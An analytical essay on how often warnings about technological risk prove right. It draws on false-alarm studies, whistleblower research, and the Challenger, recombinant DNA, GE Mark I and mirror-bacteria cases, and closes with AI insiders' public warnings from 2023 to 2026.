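Critics of cautious regulation often argue that it leads governments to act on imaginary dangers. The European Environment Agency published a volume on neglected warnings in 2001. Its editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution, but got none they thought suitable. For a chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find such cases. They collected 88 alarms that somebody had called false or excessive, and checked each against the conclusions of international scientific panels, or of national bodies and journal articles where no such panel had reported.

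| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had overlooked other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

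The definition of a false alarm largely explains why the last figure is so small. A case counted only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more on the scale used), that the activity did not pose it.

The first condition excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original article's twelve authors withdrew their support for the claim. Most people would call this a false alarm, and a harmful one, since fewer British children were vaccinated as a result. But health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classified the claim as an alarm that regulators ignored. That category therefore mixes false warnings with true ones, such as those about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of the women who used it.

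The second condition sets a higher standard for calling an alarm false than for calling a risk real. Mobile phones remained unsettled because most studies had covered less than ten years of use, and cancers can take longer to appear. Any new product will be in that position for years. Acid rain, by contrast, counted as a real risk because it had damaged some highly sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. A government assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected, so a prediction of widespread forest death in America would have been mostly wrong, but it would still be in the top row of the table.

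The same list gives very different results under other definitions. The 28 real risks are 32% of all 88 cases. They are 65% of the 43 cases left after excluding the unsettled cases, the trade-offs and the cases with overlooked risks, and assuming that every alarm regulators ignored was false. If only the real risks and the four accepted false alarms are counted, 88% of the warnings were right.

None of these figures is the share of all warnings that proved true, because the 88 cases are not a sample of all warnings. They are alarms that somebody had called false, and a few authors supplied most of them. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* is cited for 28. Hansen and Tickner accepted two of those 28 as false alarms and judged six to be real risks. That is a poor record for those who called the alarms false, but it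 doesn't measure how often warnings are wrong. The definition of a false alarm used here also excludes false warnings that regulators ignored, so a country with 1,000 warnings, 600 of them false, would have only four cases if its regulators had ignored the other 596 false ones.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers. Their evidence doesn't support this, because they never counted the neglected dangers by an equally strict definition. It does support the narrower conclusion that people who complain of needless regulation are often wrong about the science or describe cases in which no regulation took place. They admit that other researchers might sort some of the cases differently. They also suggest that regulators may act on few false alarms because rule-making is slow, affected industries fight back, and officials who acknowledge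 a danger then have to do something about it.

Of the four accepted false alarms, only saccharin and food irradiation concerned technologies. The other two, swine flu and southern corn leaf blight, are natural diseases. The swine flu case is still relevant because it shows that dissenters can also be right when they are less alarmed than the field. In 1976, after a new strain infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey and killed one, President Ford consulted leading influenza experts, who voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole country. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. A British team gave the virus to six volunteers, saw only minor symptoms in four, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine appeared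 to cause a rare nerve disease in some recipients.

A warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists learned only later that the mechanism appears not to operate in humans. Hansen and Tickner think that the officials who required a warning label in 1977 acted sensibly given what they knew. An insider whose warning turns out to be false may also have judged the evidence well, so a single false warning should not count heavily against them.

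### The same alarm, judged twice

Some alarms appear in both studies. In November 1959 the American health secretary warned that some cranberries carried traces of a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. Mazur called this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner classed it as unsettled. The verdicts are compatible because Mazur asked whether the fear had proved justified, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether anybody had shown with high confidence that the residue was harmless. A weak suspicion that nobody fully refuted therefore counts as a false alarm under Mazur's test and as unsettled under Hansen and Tickner's.

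Other differences are harder to explain in this way. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur for seven of the alleged false alarms on their list, including mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate (MSG), but they accepted none of the seven as false alarms. They judged mercury and MSG to be real risks. If Mazur classed both as false alarms, as the list implies, accepting their verdicts would raise his count of valid warnings from 18 of 31 (58%) to 20 (65%). Some of the disagreement probably depends on how people interpreted the warnings. Mercury is certainly poisonous in large enough amounts, but whether a warning about it was true depends on whether it meant that some fish are unsafe for some people or that ordinary shoppers were in danger.

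Anyone using either study therefore has to decide what would make the new warning true before looking at the old ones. "AI will do serious harm" is more like the broad claims that Hansen and Tickner readily counted as real risks, but "AI will kill everyone within ten years" is so specific that vindicated warnings about food and chemicals provide very little evidence about it.

### What happened at firms accused by their own staff

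Employees who accuse their companies of fraud are insiders, and researchers have followed what later happened at those companies. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, studied 218 cases between 1989 and 2004 in which employees alleged financial misconduct. Some allegations had appeared in the press, and others came from complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an American agency that handles whistleblowers' retaliation claims.

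In the five days around an employee's public allegation, the accused firm's shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market, and by 7.3% when the employee said that the firm had manipulated its earnings. Firms accused in the press later had to correct their published accounts more often than similar firms did, and they faced more shareholder lawsuits. In both groups, the accused firms' business results and share returns were also relatively poor.

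Of these outcomes, the corrected accounts are the best evidence that the employees were right, since a firm that restates its earnings admits that the earlier figures were wrong. The fall in the share price shows only that investors took the allegation seriously or expected it to be expensive. Lawsuits are ambiguous, because the allegation itself may lead shareholders to sue. The cases that reached the press are probably stronger than average, since editors prefer stories they can support. The comparison shows only that accused firms had more trouble as a group, not what share of the 218 employees were right.

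Bowen and colleagues also found that employees were more likely to go public when they could expect a share of any settlement. The reward may attract opportunists, but it may also persuade honest people who feared losing their jobs to speak up.

A later paper, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared penalties in American enforcement cases with and without a whistleblower. According to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), when a whistleblower was involved, firms were 8.5% more likely to face financial sanctions and employees were 6.6% more likely to face criminal sanctions. Firms' penalties were $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without, although the researchers warn that the data was heavily skewed. Insiders may have supplied evidence that strengthened these cases, or they may have come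 forward mainly when the misconduct was serious. The study can't show how often whistleblowers are right, because it left out every allegation that led to no enforcement.

OSHA's figures on corporate whistleblowers don't measure how often their accusations were true. Between 2006 and 2016, OSHA dismissed 66% of the complaints that employees brought under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud, and only 20% ended well for the employee. OSHA was deciding whether the employer had illegally punished the employee, so someone who was right about the fraud could still lose because the firm had fired her for another reason.

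Stubben and Welch (2020) found that firms whose employees made more reports through internal hotlines later had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Taken at face value, this suggests that more internal criticism is a sign of less danger. One explanation is that employees report more when they expect managers to listen, and managers who listen can fix problems before anyone sues. A hundred internal complaints at an AI company could therefore be a better sign than none. It would help to know whether the company had made it easy to complain, just as it helps, when counting public critics, to know whether insiders are barred from speaking.

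Even a precise accuracy rate for fraud accusations would be a poor guide to warnings about a technology. An employee who reports fraud is describing something that has already happened, and she may have seen the false entries herself. Investigators can demand the invoices, emails and bank records that fraud leaves behind, but they cannot check a forecast of disaster in ten years by reading a company's files. The whistleblower studies are therefore more useful for judging what insiders report about the present, such as hidden accidents or skipped safety tests, than for judging their forecasts.

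### What the collections leave out

People who study technology lack the kind of record that weather forecasters have. Forecasters log every tornado warning and other people record the tornadoes, so the share of warnings that are false alarms can be calculated. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) puts that share at 75% in the United States. Roughly seven in ten confirmed tornadoes had a warning. At these rates, 400 warnings would include about 100 correct ones and 300 false alarms, and about 43 other tornadoes would strike without warning.

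A source that is wrong three times in four can still deserve attention. Suppose a town has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a tornado on a given stormy afternoon, and a warning raises this to 25%. The warning moves the odds from 1:999 to 1:3, a likelihood ratio of 333. The share of warnings that come true is a poor measure of how informative they are unless we also know how likely the danger was before the warning. Mazur's 58% has the same limitation. Warnings that were right 58% of the time would be very informative if most widely used technologies were safe, but almost worthless if most were harmful.

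Nobody logs every warning about technology. An engineer's warning memo is forgotten if nothing goes wrong, but if the machine later explodes, investigators find the memo and newspapers print it. Collections of warnings compiled after disasters therefore contain too many correct ones. Starting from a list of public controversies, as Mazur did, reduces this bias but leaves out warnings that never became controversial. The magazine Choice noted in its review of Mazur's book that no comparable study exists of warnings that nobody heeded or hyped and that later proved true. There is also no such study of quiet warnings that proved false, and there may be many more of those.

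Disasters that nobody predicted don't change the share of warnings that were right, but they give outsiders less reason to feel reassured when nobody has warned of a danger. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons, which destroy ozone, around 1930, and chemists first explained the danger in 1974. Before then, a search for insiders worried about the ozone layer would have found none, and a survey of the field would have been no more useful, because experts can't give a sensible probability to a danger that none of them has thought of.

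Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meats, can form substances in the body that cause cancer. A ban could have brought back botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning that nitrites prevent. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the cancer-causing substances. ACSH still put nitrites on its list of unfounded scares. It would be hard to tell from deaths alone whether the warning had worked or had never been needed.

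Counting a warning as right only if harm followed can badly distort the record, because warnings that governments act on in time look false. Suppose that 60 of 100 warnings concern real dangers, and that governments deal with 30 of those in time. A historian using this method will count 30 warnings as right and 70 as false. If governments deal with 50 of the real dangers, the historian will count only ten warnings as right, even though the warnings are just as good.

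Researchers can sometimes distinguish a false warning from one that prevented harm by looking at places where nobody acted. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the winter after the American vaccinations, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so vaccination can't explain why it failed to spread. Researchers can also test the hazard directly. A poisonous chemical is still poisonous after a ban, and toxicologists can keep studying it, so Mazur could have judged a warning valid even if the government had acted on it at once. Neither method works well for a warning that a company will lose control of its own technology. If the company changes its plans because an engineer objected, nobody can observe what the original plan would have done, and if the feared disaster would affect the whole world, there is no unaffected country to compare.

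## Cases in which insiders disagreed with the accepted estimate

Collections of past warnings mix insiders with journalists, campaigners and toxicologists, but four well-documented cases centre on insiders: engineers on the Space Shuttle, the biologists who first spliced DNA, three nuclear engineers at General Electric (GE), and scientists who had been working towards mirror-image bacteria. These cases show what each group knew, whose estimate it disputed, what its members lost by speaking out, and which parts of the warning proved correct. Because there are only four and they are famous, they can't show how often insiders are right.

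### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, wrote in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from NASA's managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

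Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether to fit the Shuttle with explosives so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was falling on a city. He looked at nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 of which had failed. He put the Shuttle's risk at about 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people on board the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

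Feynman (1987) describes a meeting at the Marshall Space Flight Center, where he asked three engineers and their manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that the main engines would make a flight fail. All three engineers wrote roughly 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then changed this to 100% "minus epsilon", and finally said epsilon was 1 in 100,000.

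Engineers at different organisations disagreed about the risk from the Shuttle's main engines. According to Feynman's appendix, engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The makers were the least worried of the engineers, as the developers were in the nanotechnology survey. No Shuttle was lost to a main engine failure in 135 flights, though one engine shut down on the way to orbit in 1985. The chance of 135 flights without such a loss would be 99% on Rocketdyne's figure, 64% on Marshall's and 13% on the consultant's (taken as 1.5%). On the engines alone, the record therefore slightly supports the lower estimates, although NASA also improved the engines after 1986.

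The record for the whole vehicle is much clearer, because NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights would have been 24%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million, or about 260,000 times smaller. The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA director who put the agency's estimate before Challenger at 1 in 10,000, which still makes the two losses about 2,700 times less probable than the engineers' estimate does.

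Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collected other estimates, which the table combines with Feynman's.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
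| Working engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| NASA's hindsight estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Actual losses, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or 1 in 67.5 |

The hindsight estimate came from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which applied NASA's latest risk model, based on 30 years of experience, to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. A collectSPACE news report gives slightly higher risks from NASA's internal study, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. So the engineers who seemed alarmist to their managers had probably underestimated the early risk by a factor of about ten.

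The Shuttle's early flights alone could not have revealed that the risk of failure was 1 in 12 per flight rather than 1 in 100. The Shuttle flew safely 24 times and failed on the 25th, a sequence only 1.3 times as probable at the higher risk as at the lower. The higher estimate depends on what NASA later learned about two faults: leaking joints in the booster rockets, which destroyed Challenger, and foam that broke off the fuel tank, which destroyed Columbia.

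Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials had treated each safe flight as evidence that the booster joints were sound. Hot gas sometimes eroded the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal the joints. Because the worst erosion was only a third as deep as a cut that had made a ring fail in a test, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not meant to erode at all. He wrote that if a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack goes a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

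Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried more specifically about the cold, which stiffens rubber. The forecast for the night before the launch was 18 to 26°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The Public's Radio reports that one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers and executives advised NASA to wait. NASA officials objected that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F. The engineers answered that the damage had been far worse in the cold, but they couldn't prove that the rings would fail. Thiokol would owe a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and its $800 million contract was due for renewal. A senior vice president told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the executives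 reversed their advice.

The engineers argued in private, so outsiders had no warning. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval had none either, because managers at Marshall never told them of the objections. The engineers who spoke up suffered for it even after the explosion proved them right. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, who had told the commission about the advice not to launch, and gave him a better job only after members of Congress threatened its future NASA contracts. According to an obituary quoted in Physics Today, the company cut Boisjoly off from space work, and colleagues shunned him.

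The accepted estimate of the Shuttle's risk, 1 in 100,000, came from managers, not from a survey. An anonymous poll of the Shuttle's engineers in 1985 would probably have produced a median much closer to 1 in 100. The case therefore supports surveying a whole technical staff at least as strongly as it supports trusting a few dissenters.

NASA's managers also had a reason to distrust alarming numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that NASA preferred to rely on careful design and avoided quantitative risk analysis. During the Apollo programme, an analysis had put the chance of success below 5%, and NASA's administrator stopped the assessments because he feared the damage such numbers could do. Apollo then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts and brought all seven crews home. That far too pessimistic estimate had helped persuade NASA to stop making estimates, which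 left the managers' confidence in the Shuttle largely unchecked.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and give laboratory workers cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

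In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. His colleagues included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed a practical way of copying spliced DNA in bacteria, and James Watson, who had helped discover DNA's structure. According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, the group asked for a temporary halt to experiments with animal tumour viruses and to those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that many scientists protested but every laboratory observed the halt.

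The signatories had invented the methods and other laboratories were asking them for materials, so they could see how soon such experiments would become easy. They had no private evidence that the results would be dangerous. In their letter they called the hazards "potential". Neither they nor the scientists who objected gave a probability, so there was no accepted estimate to disagree with. An outsider who trusted the signatories completely would have learned that the risk deserved study but not that it was high.

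The signatories suffered far less for speaking out than the Thiokol engineers did. They delayed some of their own experiments, but the halt applied equally to their rivals, so nobody fell behind by observing it. Speaking out didn't harm their careers either. Berg later won a Nobel Prize, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Listeners could still give weight to the signatories' reputations, because people who had invented the technique had little reason to exaggerate its dangers.

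In February 1975, Berg and others gathered scientists in the field, 134 by TIME's count, at Asilomar in California. The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), describes the meeting's purpose as reviewing the research and finding ways to deal with its possible hazards. The participants agreed that most of the work should resume with precautions matched to the suspected risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

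Watson decided even sooner that the alarm was a mistake. He regretted signing the letter and campaigned against the rules. No known epidemic or cancer has come from the experiments he had once wanted to stop. The precautions can explain little of this, because the NIH dropped most of them and biologists then did similar work in thousands of laboratories. If the letter is read as a claim that the experiments were dangerous, it was probably a false alarm.

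The signatories asked only for time to assess the risks. Suppose that delaying research by a pause does one unit of harm, that the worst accident would do 10,000 units, and that using the pause to plan precautions would halve the chance of such an accident. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 1 in 5,000, and nobody in 1974 had grounds to be sure that it was lower. The same arithmetic could justify stopping almost any research, however, if someone imagines a large enough accident. In this case, the harm from delay was limited because the halt covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, until scientists met to review it.

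Most of the useful information came after the halt. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice under strict containment. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. This was close to a direct test of what Berg's colleagues had feared. The strongest defence of the 1974 letter is therefore that it led to rules under which biologists could test the danger and then relax the rules. Watson's complaint is stronger against the years of restrictions on tumour-virus research than against the original seven-month halt.

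### Three engineers at General Electric

In February 1976 Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from GE's nuclear division in California. TIME describes them as middle managers who gave up well-paid jobs to campaign full time for a ballot measure that would curb the building of reactors in the state. Minor wrote in his resignation letter that reactors and nuclear weapons were "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". That June, voters rejected the measure by about two to one. The three men later set up a consulting firm.

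The accepted estimate, then only a few months old, came from the Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had led for the government. The final version appeared in October 1975 and put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team had listed the ways a reactor could fail, estimated the probability of each step, and combined those probabilities. Like the figure for the Shuttle, the estimate did not come from a survey.

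Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years by the end of 2012 and had three accidents in which a core melted: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate Rasmussen predicted. If his rate had been right for all these reactors, the expected number of accidents would have been about 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident, although cores melted in three reactors there, because a single event caused it.

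This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, whose figure was for American reactors. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that American regulators would not have licensed. By 2012, American reactors had run for a total of nearly 4,000 reactor-years, with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of melts would be about 0.2 and the chance of at least one would be about 18%, so the American record is too short to refute the estimate.

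The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the trouble at Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because of poor control-room instruments, which Rasmussen's study had left out of the relevant calculation. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known kind of risk, and one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to Rasmussen's prediction. On this view, his team was fairly accurate about the dangers it had thought of, and most of its error came from dangers it had not thought of. An official review had already criticised the study for greatly understating its uncertainty. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

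None of this shows that the GE engineers were right, because their best-documented complaint was about a different stage of an accident. Bridenbaugh had worked on the Mark I containment, the steel structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the reactor fails. In this design, steam from a broken pipe rushes into a ring-shaped pool of water and condenses, so the containment can be smaller and cheaper. Bridenbaugh told ABC News (2011) that the designers had not allowed for the sudden forces, or dynamic loads, that the steam would exert. The core partly melted at Three Mile Island, but that reactor came from another manufacturer and had a different kind of containment, which held. That accident counts slightly against Rasmussen's estimate but is no evidence about the Mark I.

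Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on the engineers' claims within three weeks. Its published record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to nearly 1,800 pages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisers met in public in March to review safety matters raised by the three men and by Robert Pollard, an engineer who had resigned from the commission (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1976, transcript).

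The complaint about the containment proved justified. A later Nuclear Regulatory Commission report lists the loads that the original design considered, such as pressure, heat, earthquakes and the weight of water. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the commission issued guidance on reinforcing the structure in 1980. Plant owners fitted devices that spread out the steam, added deflectors to break up the pressure, and strengthened the supports. The Center for Public Integrity reports that regulators were also worried about this type of containment as early as 1972. One of them, Joseph Hendrie, later explained that rejecting it after licensing plants that used it would have disrupted too much of the regulatory system, so outsiders would have been wrong to treat the licences as a purely technical verdict.

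In 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which had been designed for one of 5.7 metres, and cut the power to its cooling systems. The reactors that melted had Mark I containments, and reporters sought out Bridenbaugh as a man who had been proved right. He was more careful, telling Today that, as far as he knew, the plant's owners had fixed the flaws he had identified. The containments withstood pressures above their design limits for days, but a large amount of radioactivity escaped. This fits a broader doubt about the design better than his original complaint. In 1986 Harold Denton, then the commission's head of reactor regulation, expressed that doubt at an industry conference, saying he had less confidence in GE's containments than in larger dry ones, according to ABC News.

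Minor's claim about all life on the planet has not come true, though it also covered nuclear weapons and set no date. A listener in 1976 could reasonably have believed the engineers about the steam, because they had personal knowledge of the containment. The same listener could reasonably have given little extra weight to their opinion on the planet's future, since they knew little about it that other informed people did not.

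### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, which are promising as drugs because natural enzymes cannot easily break them down, so they last longer in the body. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be a whole living cell made of reversed molecules.

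In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science*, and in a technical report of about 300 pages, that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and had stopped. The group also included immunologists, ecologists and two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check also depend on those shapes. The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium could escape many of these defences, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. They thought building one was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

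The builders could not have identified this danger from their own knowledge alone, because a chemist working on a mirror cell knows how to make its parts but needs an immunologist to judge whether it could infect a mouse. Scientists who work on building such cells and scientists who study their possible effects wrote the warning together, which removes one common reason for discounting either group. However, the 38 authors spent months discussing the same analysis, so their judgements were not independent. As in 1974, they were not disputing a published estimate. Nobody had surveyed biologists about mirror bacteria, and the authors did not put a probability on the disaster they described.

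The main scientific objection is that a mirror bacterium might starve. Most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it, just as mirror-image food would be mostly useless to us. The scientists who issued the warning had anticipated this objection and replied that ordinary bacteria can grow on some nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Whether a mirror bacterium could grow fast enough on these inside an animal remains uncertain. Other scientists accept the warning about whole cells but worry about how far restrictions would extend. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that living mirror cells are a distant prospect and that fear of them should not stop useful work on mirror molecules.

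Much of the debate is now about which research to allow. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to make proteins, would let chemists manufacture mirror-image drugs cheaply, but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. The warning persuaded the committee, but its recommendation is not independent evidence of the danger, because the committee relied largely on the same published analysis.

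Nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium would spread, and if everyone follows the advice not to make one, nobody will see it tested. Scientists can still test parts of the argument safely, for example by measuring how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins, or how well ordinary bacteria survive in an animal when they can use only nutrients without handedness. The results could raise or lower the estimated risk, as the mouse experiments did for recombinant DNA, but they would not show how a whole mirror organism behaves. Following the advice would also disrupt less research than the 1974 pause did, because the scientists who signed the 1974 letter were ready to do the experiments they paused, while no laboratory is close to making a mirror bacterium.

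### How far the cases can be compared

Insiders did not dispute a field average in any of the four cases. The Shuttle engineers disagreed with their managers, and the GE engineers resigned soon after one team had published its calculations. The two groups of biologists issued warnings before anyone had produced a numerical estimate. The thousandfold gap at NASA therefore doesn't show how far an AI critic's estimate is likely to be from the average in a survey of AI researchers, or which is more likely to be right.

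The insiders were most accurate on narrow claims about equipment they had worked on. Cold O-rings did leak, and regulators did require stronger containments. Investigators can also check such claims most easily, so the insiders' broader fears may look less accurate partly because they are harder to confirm. These correct claims do not show that engineers' technical worries are usually justified, since nobody collected the worries of engineers whose machines kept working.

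Luck also affects which cases become famous. If the early Shuttle had a 1 in 100 chance of failure on each flight, it had a 78% chance of completing its first 25 flights without a loss. If it had, few outsiders would have heard of the engineers' estimate, though the estimate would have been just as accurate.

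## Insider criticism of AI, 2023 to 2026

Unlike those four cases, the dispute over AI has large surveys of the field alongside the insiders' warnings. The insiders have also become numerous. Hinton left Google in May 2023, and by the summer of 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a single letter.

### From Hinton to Amodei

Hinton was 75 when he left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He worried mostly about what later systems would do, and did not accuse Google of misconduct.

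Later that month he signed the one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Time reported that many of the leading signatories, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, held senior posts at AI companies and the technology firms that fund them. In March, another open letter had called for a six-month pause in AI development, but the most powerful people at the AI companies had not signed it.

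Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies know things about their systems and safeguards that the public doesn't, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking about them. They mentioned extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI but gave no probability. They asked companies not to silence or punish people who raise concerns about risk, and to give them an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. *Time* reported that 11 of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked there withheld their names.

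On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of nearly a dozen companies published "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories later reached 1,386. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

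*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects comments that show how much the signatories' views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI. His colleague Dean Ball wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks disaster is. Nate Soares complained that the wording was too soft, since officials would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz would also have liked stronger wording, but thinks fewer people would have signed.

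Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. His public statements were mostly a forecast and a report of what his colleagues believe.

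Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the attempt to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". An outsider should probably give this remark more weight than Hubinger's forecast of extinction, because Hubinger would know first-hand whether such a plan exists.

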